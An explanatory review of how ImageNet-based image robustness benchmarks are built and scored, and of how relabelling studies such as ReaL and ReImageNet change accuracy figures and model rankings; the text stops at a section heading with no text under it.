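# How benchmark construction shapes measured progress in image robustness research

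## How image robustness benchmarks are built and scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class, such as "lighthouse" or "dragonfly", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a training set, a large collection of pictures labelled with their classes. Researchers then test the classifier on a test set, which contains labelled pictures not used in training. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first answer matches the single recorded label. A classifier that matches the label on 38,000 of 50,000 images has a top-1 accuracy of 76%, and each additional percentage point means 500 more matches.

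Test images matter mainly as stand-ins for the images a model will be given later. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the assumption that researchers are interested in the error rate over a whole, unknown distribution of labelled images and estimate it from a sample. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way, so sampling error is a smaller concern than the possibility that later images may come from a different distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the images in a model's training set and the images it is tested or used on, and a robust classifier is one that keeps working despite such a difference.

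Classifiers encounter shifts in their data when they leave the laboratory. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) mentions health care providers in Thailand, who found that laboratory-tuned classifiers for diabetic eye disease did worse in the field. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points to self-driving cars and robots, where a misclassified image can hurt someone. Shifts are difficult partly because a classifier can rely on whatever accompanies an object. Cows in photographs tend to stand on green pasture, and *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) warns that a model may predict "cow" mostly because of the grass. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. A test set gathered in the same way as the training set will seldom expose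 the problem, because it contains the same correlation.

Researchers compare a model's accuracy on a standard test set, built like the training data, with its accuracy on a shifted test set that differs from that data. The standard test set is usually ImageNet's, and most shifted test sets reuse ImageNet's classes, labelling procedure or images.

### How ImageNet got its labels

The name "ImageNet" can refer to a large image database or to the much smaller selection from it used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) introduced the database, which was meant to illustrate most English nouns and had grown to some 14 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran from 2010 to 2017. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), practitioners who say "ImageNet"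 typically mean the classification data of the 2012 competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of that data as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The organisers keep the test labels secret, and most papers instead report results on the validation images, which serve as the standard test set.

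The classes came from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, where "husky" falls under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". In the competition's first year, the organisers drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones. The following year they changed 321 categories, dropping entries such as "New Zealand beach" because the object had no clear location in the picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and did not change the list again.

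The formal rule for choosing classes is that no class may be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so a list that includes "husky" cannot include "dog". Classes can still appear together in photographs, since a picture of a car usually shows a car wheel as well. Some even overlap in meaning, as the list includes both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "tub" and "bathtub". *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) treats these as classes whose pictures often belong under more than one label.

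To collect candidate images for each class, Deng and colleagues sent its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. Search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team created more queries by adding a word from the parent category if the class's dictionary definition contained that word. For example, they expanded "whippet" to "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per class on average. They needed that many because only about one search result in ten showed the right class.

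The search term determines an image's label. A picture returned for "whippet" has "whippet" as its proposed label, and the remaining steps determine only whether it is included in the dataset.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked the candidate images. Each worker saw a set of images with the definition of a single class and a link to its Wikipedia page, and marked the images that contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged workers to accept images regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects, because the dataset's makers wanted variety. Several workers judged each image, and it entered the dataset only if a convincing majority marked it.

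The size of the majority required depended on the class. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample from each class, and Deng and colleagues used those votes to compute how much confidence each tally gave. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. With two in favour and one against, the figures fell to 85% and 68%. For each remaining image in the class, workers kept voting until the confidence passed a preset threshold.

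Voting is a sensible way to label more than a million pictures, but it is a narrower task than classification, because workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other 999 classes were. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces two systematic problems to that gap.

ImageNet gives each image one label, even if the image contains objects from several classes. For example, a photograph of a soldier in a spiked helmet fits both "pickelhaube", the class for the helmet, and "military uniform". If the photograph came from a search for the helmet, workers confirmed that it contained one, and "pickelhaube" became its only label, even if the uniform filled most of the frame. A classifier that answers "military uniform" is therefore marked wrong, although the uniform is plainly visible. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct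 if the recorded label is among the model's first five answers, partly fixes this problem, but it also forgives real mistakes on images that contain a single object.

The other problem is that some classes look alike. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who is shown a terrier under one breed's name, and isn't told about the other 23, will probably accept it. If the search engine returned the wrong breed, the workers voting on the image are unlikely to catch the mistake, so the label depends on how accurate the search was. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five annotation errors, but an image with a correct label can also show a second ImageNet class.

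An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who say that it contains the proposed class. Researchers now use this by-product of the voting procedure as a rough measure of how clearly an image shows the class. Anyone who rebuilds the test set has to choose the minimum selection frequency for including an image.

### Ways to make a shifted test set

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divide shifts into natural ones, which use only unmodified images, and synthetic ones, which come from altering existing images to test robustness. The division is useful but gives little information about how a benchmark's makers chose its images, and methods vary considerably within each category.

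The most direct method is to collect new photographs. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNetV2, following the original ImageNet process as closely as they could. They took 10,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original task and instructions. They were trying to avoid a distribution shift, so any that remains is unintended.

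*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of everyday objects. For the dataset, 5,982 workers photographed objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an object they had from a list of ten names, and a phone app then randomly assigned one of four kinds of room, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles, to break the usual link between an object and its surroundings. The name the worker had picked became the photograph's label once a checker agreed that it matched. The team collected 95,824 photographs and discarded about 48% of them, many because workers without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. ImageNet classifiers can be scored only on the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

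Some benchmarks create a distribution shift by replacing photographs with other kinds of images. ImageNet's annotators were instructed to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes. Its creators collected the drawings through Google Images searches beginning "sketch of" and deleted irrelevant results by hand. Where fewer than 50 drawings remained, they flipped and rotated some to reach 50, so even this natural set contains a few altered images. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 renditions, such as cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys, in 200 classes. Its creators favoured classes that were hard to confuse with one another and had many renditions online (strawberries were easier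 to find than radiators).

A third approach, the failure screen, starts from a large pool and keeps the pictures that models get wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* built ImageNet-A this way, using images downloaded from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo under user-supplied labels and tags. The paper ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each picture. It removed the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. It then capped each type of confusion at 15 images and picked clear examples by hand from what remained. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 screen cut 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the cap cut those to 1,452, and hand selection left 80, about one in a thousand of the original downloads. The images in ImageNet-A are all real, unaltered photographs, but they are far from a representative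 sample of what people photograph.

ImageNet-Hard applies a stricter screen to images from seven existing sets. Taesiri and colleagues tested each image on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on an internet-scale collection of images. They showed CLIP 324 views of each image, at 36 scales and nine positions, and kept the image only if CLIP failed on all of them. That left 13,925 images. Some of these had doubtful labels rather than being hard, so the team removed 295 hopeless cases, then 2,280 more after human review, and finally 370 from overlapping classes such as "tub" and "bathtub", leaving 10,980.

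The last method keeps the same photographs but alters their pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and camera noise, each at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, consists of 75 versions of the same test set. The corruptions don't change what object a photograph shows, so the images keep their original labels, including any that were wrong.

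| Set | Year | Size | Source of images | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | 10,000 | Flickr, similar upload period to ImageNet | Search query, then Mechanical Turk vote |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | 50,000 in 313 classes (113 shared with ImageNet) | Photographs taken by workers at home | Object requested, then manual check |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | 7,500 in 200 classes | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo; ResNet-50 failures only | User labels and tags, then human review |
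| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | 50,000 | Google Images, black and white | Search query, then cleaning by the makers |
| ImageNet-C | 2019 | 75 altered versions of the validation images | ImageNet validation images | Inherited from ImageNet |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | 30,000 in 200 classes | Mainly Flickr | Search query, then Mechanical Turk workers and graduate students |
| ImageNet-Hard | 2023 | 10,980 | Seven existing sets; CLIP failures only | Inherited, partly rechecked by people |

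ImageNet-D combines these methods. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to draw objects in odd settings from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", and took each image's label from its prompt. They kept the images that several models misclassified, then had people check them. The 4,835 images are neither unmodified photographs nor alterations of existing ones, so the categories "natural" and "synthetic" do not fit them well.

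### What a score leaves open

Scoring is mostly plain top-1 accuracy, with some bookkeeping. A 200-class set leaves out many of the fine distinctions that make ImageNet difficult, so a fair comparison takes standard accuracy on the same 200 classes, as Taori and colleagues do for ImageNet-A. ImageNet-C has a score of its own, which adjusts for the fact that fog hides more than a change of brightness does. For each kind of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition:

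corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

For each of 15 types of image corruption, a model's score is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, so lower is better. If the sums are 2.4 and 3.0, the model scores 80%. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores.

If a new training method raises a model's score on a robustness test set by five points, the model may have become more robust, better at recognising objects in general, or both. General improvement would also raise its score on the standard test set. Effective robustness, which is the accuracy on the robustness set beyond what standard accuracy predicts, is an attempt to separate the two effects.

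A model's score can also rise because of how the test set was built. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's labelling procedure and ImageNet-C reuses its labels, so a model can score higher on either by learning ImageNet's labelling conventions, such as labelling a picture of a soldier in a spiked helmet "pickelhaube", without recognizing objects any better. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so a model can score higher than ResNet-50 by making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many on ordinary pictures.

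How much of a shift a benchmark presents also depends on the model's training data. ImageNet excludes cartoons and tattoos, but the web is full of them, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for a web-scale model, one trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images. Test images can also end up in a training set themselves. To guard against this, Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that copies would be easy to spot, and they forbade any training on the set.

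Five things can raise a model's score on a robustness benchmark: greater robustness, better standard accuracy, quirks of the labels, the selection of images, and training data that resembles the test data. Robustness researchers need to determine how much of a reported gain comes from each.

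## Studies that correct the labels

Quirks of the labels are the easiest to isolate of the five things that can raise a robustness score. Researchers keep the test images and the models' predictions, write new labels, and score the predictions again, so any change in the scores comes from the labels. Most of this work concerns the standard test set, but it also matters for robustness because researchers compare accuracy on any shifted test set with accuracy on the standard one.

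### Several right answers in one picture

In 2020, Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ten from each class. Workers could not keep all 1,000 classes in mind, so the team first made a short list of labels for each image. They pooled the top five predictions of ten models, ranging from AlexNet to far more accurate networks, and added the recorded label, which gave about 14 candidates. Mechanical Turk workers then answered ImageNet's original yes-or-no question about each candidate, and the team dropped most of the candidates that few workers accepted. For the 6,761 images where more than one label still looked plausible, new workers saw the remaining candidates side by side. They chose one label for each distinct object and identified the main object.

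The sample included 2,156 images, more than a fifth of the total, with objects from two or more classes. Every model the team tested had a top-1 accuracy roughly ten percentage points lower on these images than on the rest. The gap nearly vanished when the team rescored the same predictions by multi-label accuracy, which counts a model's top prediction as correct if it matches any class that annotators found in the image. The models had mostly recognised an object in the multi-object images, but often not the one ImageNet had labelled.

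On 650 of the 2,156 images, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the recorded label. These images help test whether models have learned quirks of the dataset. A model that always named the most prominent object would miss the recorded label every time, and a model that picked between two objects at random would match it about half the time. Real models matched it far more often than random choice would, so they must use some cue to which of the visible objects ImageNet's makers had searched for. For the soldier in the spiked helmet, the likely cue is the combination of helmet and uniform. Pictures collected for "pickelhaube" often include a military uniform, but pictures collected for "military uniform" seldom include a pickelhaube, so a network can learn from the training set that the two together indicate the label "pickelhaube".

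Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They began with 19 models and narrowed them to six whose proposed labels covered nearly all those that five experts had accepted on 256 trial images. If all the models agreed with the recorded label, the team kept it without human review. For the other 24,889 images, five raters judged up to eight candidate labels at a time, answering yes, no or maybe, and a statistical model weighted each rater's answers by that rater's estimated error rate. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the remaining 3,163 images, which had no accepted label, and named the multi-label accuracy on the rest "ReaL accuracy", for "reassessed labels".

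Recent gains looked smaller on the new labels. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, the best single model in the study, accuracy rose by 10.1 points on the original labels, from 78.2% to 88.4%, but by only 5.8 points on ReaL, from 84.8% to 90.6%. Among the less accurate half of the models, an extra point on the original labels was associated with 0.86 of a point on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, it was associated with 0.51. Some of the difference arises because the new labels leave fewer errors to remove. But the share of errors removed was also smaller. Noisy Student made 47% fewer errors than ResNet-152 by the original labels and 38% fewer by ReaL.

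Beyer and colleagues also measured how well models had learned ImageNet's labeling quirks. They imagined an "unbiased oracle" that knows every valid label for an image and picks one at random. If ImageNet had also recorded a valid label at random, no model could be expected to match the recorded label more often than this oracle. Photographs of desktop computers usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well, so the oracle would match the recorded label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and the much older VGG-16 did so 60.0% of the time. Over 253 classes with this kind of ambiguity, the best recent models did better than the oracle overall, so part of the progress on ImageNet came from guessing better which valid label had been recorded.

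### Rankings and remaining mistakes

If stronger models are better at guessing the recorded label, correcting the labels might change how models rank. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked this for 34 models in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning, which finds labels that may be wrong from a model's predicted probabilities, to flag 5,440 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each image. For 2,916 images, fewer than three workers saw the recorded class, and for 1,428 of those, a majority agreed on the alternative that the method had proposed.

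With these images corrected or removed, the ranking of the 34 models on the full set stayed largely the same. On the 1,428 corrected images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet-large, a large and accurate network, fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

The reversal is less surprising than it sounds, because the old and new labels on each of these images exclude each other, so a model that often gives one must give the other less often. The flags and proposed corrections were also both based on a ResNet-50's probabilities, which favors models that resemble it (ResNet-50 itself rose to second). The experiment is good evidence that accurate models reproduce more of ImageNet's wrong labels, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that ResNet-18 is the better classifier on hard images.

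Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review a sample that included unflagged images, and concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to the 6% they had first reported. Much of the difference arises because the 20% includes images that show both the recorded class and another one. If only images that don't show the recorded class at all count as errors, the experts' figures imply a rate of roughly 9%.

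Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every remaining mistake of one very accurate model, a vision transformer with three billion parameters. The model had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% on 20,000 validation images that already had expert multi-label annotations from another team. Five reviewers studied the 676 apparent mistakes, sometimes at length. To confirm that a yellow car was a taxi, for example, they identified a bridge in the background and looked up what taxis in that city looked like.

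The reviewers decided that 298 of the 676 predictions were right or unclear, or that the recorded label was wrong. Of the 378 real mistakes, about 40% were "major", meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong, such as calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The corrected accuracy was 97.9%. Nearly half of the errors that a leaderboard would count against the model were therefore not real mistakes. However, the model still made more than a hundred errors that people would not make, even though it had outperformed the best human labeller in the comparison.

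The same review found 797 validation images with pixel-for-pixel copies in the training set, where each copy has a different label. Vasudevan and colleagues had multi-label annotations for some of these images, and by those annotations the training label was also valid for 219 of 331 copies. ImageNet's makers had evidently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, so a photograph found in searches for two classes could enter the dataset twice with different labels.

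A higher top-1 accuracy on the original ImageNet labels usually means a better model, although the size of the gain is unreliable. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that sorts errors in roughly the way the expert panel had, and applies it to 962 models. The program first sets aside errors that come from overlapping classes or missing labels, then confusions between similar classes, then errors with some other recognisable cause, and counts the rest as severe failures. Missing labels alone explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors, but the share of severe failures fell steadily as top-1 accuracy rose.

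### ReImageNet

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, annotated all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They trained seven annotators in-house and divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that nobody had to consider every class at once. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a working definition of each class from what they showed. The original procedure had started from the definitions. Starting from the images exposed some classes whose definitions didn't match their pictures. "Ear", for instance, is defined as a spike of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn.

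The annotators then drew a box around each object and labeled it. An object detector suggested boxes and an open version of CLIP suggested 20 classes per image, but annotators could ignore these suggestions. At first the team wanted every visible object labeled. Annotators began zooming in and finding socks a few dozen pixels tall, so the labels came to depend on how hard each person had looked. The team then limited the labels to objects that stand out on first viewing. They revised the guidelines repeatedly as such cases came up. They are now checking the finished labels in a second pass and expect to make only minor changes.

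According to the new labels, 4,150 images show one or more ImageNet classes but not the recorded one, and another 1,886 show no ImageNet class. The recorded label is therefore wrong for 6,036 images, or about 12%. A third of the images have more than one valid label.

To score a model, Volkov and colleagues leave out the set N of images with no valid class. For every other image i, they form an accepted set L*ᵢ, which contains the annotated labels plus any class that means the same thing, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop". The model's prediction pᵢ counts as correct if it is in that set:

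accuracy = (number of images outside N with pᵢ in L*ᵢ) ÷ (number of images outside N)

The scores are computed on 48,114 images, with 1,886 left out. The table shows results for seven models, scored first against the original labels and then against the new ones.

| Model | How it classifies | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
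| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| SigLIP2-g | Matches images to class names | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Compares images with labelled ImageNet training images | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

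On the original labels, EVA-02 scores 91.33 and GPT-5.4 scores 72.54, a gap of 18.8 points. On the new labels, they score 91.38 and 77.64, a gap of 13.7 points. More than a quarter of the apparent gap between a specialist classifier and a general-purpose model therefore came from the labels. Relabelling would also affect effective robustness, which depends on standard accuracy. If it moves one model's standard accuracy by five points and leaves another's unchanged, the comparison between them changes before either is tested on shifted images.

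EVA-02 gains almost nothing under the new scoring, which accepts more answers, because it also loses credit for matching wrong labels. Judging from the original-label scores with and without the 1,886 images that contain no ImageNet class, EVA-02 matched the recorded label on about 75% of those images and GPT-5.4 on about 40%. The annotators may have been too strict or missed something in some of these images, but a model could hardly match so many labels for absent objects unless it had learned how ImageNet's labels go wrong. On the 4,150 images that show only ImageNet classes other than the recorded one, GPT-5.4 gives a valid answer 44% of the time and EVA-02 34%, although EVA-02 scores higher overall.

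*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, found the same pattern across 13 models on a partial relabelling of 625 classes. With the corrected labels, multimodal language models gained 6.0 to 10.8 points, models that match images to text gained 3 to 4, and models trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.3. Their explanation is that the more a model relies on the training data, the less it benefits from the correction. The training labels came from the same process as the test labels and contain similar mistakes, so a model that has learned them already gets credit on the original test for repeating those mistakes.

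Weaker models may also gain more because they have more errors that new labels can turn into correct answers. Comparing models with similar original accuracy helps to separate this effect from that of dependence on ImageNet's labels. On the original labels of the 625 classes, the largest SigLIP 2 model and DINOv3 scored 84.1% and 84.2%. With the new labels, SigLIP 2, which matches pictures to class names, gained 3.0 points. DINOv3, which in this test looked up the most similar labelled images in ImageNet's training set, gained 1.4. The contrast is much the same under the full relabelling, so dependence on ImageNet's labels appears to matter in addition to accuracy.

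The exact gains in the partial study are less reliable because Kisel and colleagues counted every prediction as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid class. This can raise a model's accuracy by up to 4.3 points if its predictions had not matched the recorded labels on those images. The full relabelling excludes those images, and the language models still gain five or six points.

### Label errors in shifted test sets

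Nobody has relabelled the shifted test sets with similar care, so Volkov and colleagues estimated their label errors indirectly. They looked only at images on which two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. That shared answer differed from the new labels on 4.74% of these images in ImageNet, and from the recorded labels on 11.15% in ImageNetV2. If the shared answer is wrong equally often on both sets, errors in ImageNetV2's labels account for the difference of 6.41 percentage points. The models agreed on 6,801 ImageNetV2 images, so about 436 of those would have wrong labels (0.0641 × 6,801).

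They repeated the calculation for five other sets, each time computing the ImageNet baseline only on the classes in that set. One of the five, CounterAnimal, consists of animal photographs for testing whether CLIP relies on spurious correlations. The last column below is an added sensitivity check, showing what the estimate would be if the two models were jointly wrong twice as often on the shifted set as on ImageNet.

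| Set | Baseline on ImageNet | Mismatch on the set | Images where the models agree | Estimated wrong labels | Estimate with doubled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 6,801 | 436 | 114 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.57% | 14.80% | 3,541 | 433 | 342 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.97% | 4.99% | 22,622 | 456 | 0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.74% | 13.38% | 33,120 | 2,861 | 1,292 |
| ObjectNet | 5.30% | 8.96% | 11,916 | 436 | 0 |
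| CounterAnimal | 1.95% | 4.76% | 10,444 | 293 | 90 |

Volkov and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but they are lower bounds only if the two models are jointly wrong as often on the shifted set as on ImageNet. There is good reason to doubt this, because the baseline ranges from 1.95% to 5.30% depending only on which ImageNet classes are included. If changing the classes can more than double the rate, changing the images probably can too.

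ReImageNet also shows that models make many more errors on difficult images. Among images with a single valid label, SigLIP2-g correctly classifies 94% of those whose recorded label was correct, but only 43% of those whose label the annotators had to change. For GPT-5.4 the figures are 81% and 46%. Images that confuse labellers also confuse models, so a test set with more difficult images should have more label errors and more model errors.

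The expert panel's work on ImageNetV2 suggests the same conclusion. Vasudevan and colleagues sampled 100 of their model's apparent mistakes on that set and found that 47 were right answers or label problems. The share on ImageNet was 44%, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If bad labels alone had caused the extra errors on ImageNetV2, the share should have been clearly higher there. A sample of 100 could miss a moderate difference, and the panel reviewed one model's errors rather than two models' shared answers, but the result is consistent with real mistakes and label problems increasing together on ImageNetV2.

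It is harder to say how much higher the joint error rate might be, and the amount probably varies by set. ReImageNet offers a rough guide for drawings and other renditions, because it marks the validation images in which the object is a toy, drawing or similar. On the 410 such images with a single label, SigLIP2-g's error rate is about 1.4 times its rate on single-label images in general, and GPT-5.4's is about 1.1 times. Raising the baseline by 40% would cut the estimate for ImageNet-Sketch from 2,861 to about 2,230 and the estimate for ImageNet-R from 456 to about 190. ImageNet-Sketch therefore very likely has a labelling problem, but the evidence for one in ImageNet-R is weak.

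The ImageNet-A result is less certain than it looks in the table. The dataset keeps only images that a classifier got wrong, which selects for mislabelled pictures as well as truly confusing ones. Independently trained networks also tend to share more mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict, according to research that Peychev and colleagues review, although training on larger and more varied data reduces the overlap. Shared mistakes would have to be nearly six times as common on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet to explain the whole mismatch. That seems high, but nobody has measured the rate on images chosen for their difficulty.

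Another problem is that the calculation uses different standards for ImageNet and the shifted sets. On ImageNet, the shared answer is right if it names any class the annotators found. On the shifted sets, it has to match the one recorded label. If an ImageNetV2 picture shows a desk with a lamp on it, the recorded label is the lamp, and both models say "desk", the method counts a labelling error even though the label is correct. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two or more valid labels on nearly 48% of ImageNetV2 images. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models and found that single-label scoring penalises valid answers on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The estimates are best read as counts of images whose recorded label is wrong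 or incomplete, plus an unknown number of shared model mistakes.

The method misses every wrong label on images where the two models disagree, and they disagree on more than half of ImageNet-A. It also misses wrong labels that both models happen to reproduce.

### Limits of relabelling

New labels depend on how their makers collected them. The share of validation images with more than one label is 14.9% in ReaL, 21.6% in the sample by Tsipras and colleagues, and 33.3% in ReImageNet, although all three draw on the same 50,000 photographs. The choice of labels also affects model comparisons. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 on several older label sets and found EVA-02 ahead by 10.9 points on the labels of Tsipras and colleagues, by 13.9 on ReaL, and by 18.1 on the expert annotations that the 2022 panel had started from. These leads differ because of the labels rather than because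 the sets cover different images, since ReImageNet's labels give EVA-02 a lead of 13.7 to 13.8 points on each of the same three groups of images.

Some of the disagreement arises because most relabelling projects ask people to judge only the labels that models suggested, so a class that no model suggested cannot become a label. Beyer and colleagues reported that their six models covered 97.1% of the valid labels on the trial images, but their experts had picked those labels from the suggestions of 19 models, so the figure doesn't account for valid classes that all 19 missed. Missing labels show up when a new model is tested. The transformer that Vasudevan and colleagues studied gave 221 seemingly wrong answers that no earlier model had given for the same images, and the panel found that in 140 of those cases the new answer was right or the recorded label was wrong. Until someone reviews such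 answers, a relabelled test set will undercount the successes of any model that differs from those used to build it.

Suggested labels can also sway the annotators who review them. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck 2,972 images whose recorded labels they had rejected in a first pass. GPT-4o disagreed with the first-pass labels on about half of these images, and in about half of those disagreements the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. This suggests that the first pass contained many errors, and it makes language models useful assistants. But ReImageNet's second pass shows annotators similar suggestions, so some of GPT-5.4's gain could come from annotators accepting a related model's answers. The annotators do not know where a suggestion came from, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

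Corrected labels are still less reliable for animals. About 410 of the 1,000 classes are living things, many of them breeds or species that only specialists can tell apart. Beyer and colleagues trusted their raters so little on animals that they counted ImageNet's original label as a sixth vote, which carries some of the old errors into the new labels. Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals. ReImageNet includes them, but its annotators are not biologists and relied on sites such as iNaturalist. Even in the 2022 comparison, where labellers had trained for the task, the best human reached 99.0% on objects but only 95.4% on organisms. When a model and the annotators disagree about a snake, for example, it is often unclear which is wrong.

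Even with better labels, benchmark designers still have to choose a scoring rule. One ReImageNet picture, with the recorded label "computer mouse", now has eight accepted labels, including "desk", "T-shirt" and "window shade". A model that answers "window shade" gets full credit, which is reasonable if the task is to name something in the picture but odd if it is to identify its main subject. In practice, the extra labels do not seem to make images much easier. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one label and 92.3% on images with six or more, perhaps because crowded scenes are harder to begin with.

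Stricter rules, however, change the order of the models. Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one annotated object, and on these SigLIP2-g beats EVA-02 by 78.9% to 77.8%, although EVA-02 leads on whole images. They also scored models on images with several labels but only one class among the prominent objects. On these, the multimodal language model Gemma 4 beats EVA-02 by 82.0% to 74.3%, although it trails by more than 16 points on whole images. Only 323 images meet that condition, so each of those two scores is uncertain by four or five points.

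## Studies that collect the test images again

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs but kept the labelling procedure, whereas relabelling studies keep the photographs and replace the labels. If a model can recognise the 1,000 classes in general, its accuracy on the new photographs should match its accuracy on the old ones to within about a percentage point of sampling error. All the neural networks they tested lost far more than that. Much of the later research has tried to establish whether the models or the new test set caused the loss.

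### How ImageNetV2 copied ImageNet

Recht and colleagues modelled their new test set on ImageNet's validation set because its images came almost entirely from Flickr, while the training images came from several search engines. They searched Flickr for each class's WordNet synonyms and collected photographs from the year after July 2012, when the last public ImageNet data came out, extending the period for classes that ran short. Searching the original period would have risked near-copies of ImageNet's pictures, and the good images from that period might already have been used. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models classify easily. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

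At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate image. They viewed the images in grids of 48 and answered the same question ImageNet had originally used. The team hid a few ImageNet validation images in every grid. ImageNet's publications don't say what majority each class required, and the team couldn't rehire the workers from 2010, but the hidden images showed how often the new workers selected ImageNet's own pictures.

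The team then matched the two sets on selection frequency, class by class. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal ranges. If 40% of the goldfish pictures in ImageNet fell between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new goldfish pictures had to come from that range. They matched within classes because selection frequency varies a great deal between classes. Workers nearly always accepted pictures of African elephants, but often took "nail" to mean a fingernail and rejected good pictures of the fastener.

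Finally, the team looked through every chosen image and replaced bad ones, repeating this 33 times until nothing changed. In one round, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues, a larger share than in ImageNet, so the team removed some. Removing wrong images should make a test set easier, if it has any effect. The finished set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for ImageNet, so by this measure its images were very slightly clearer.

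### The drop, and the case against overfitting

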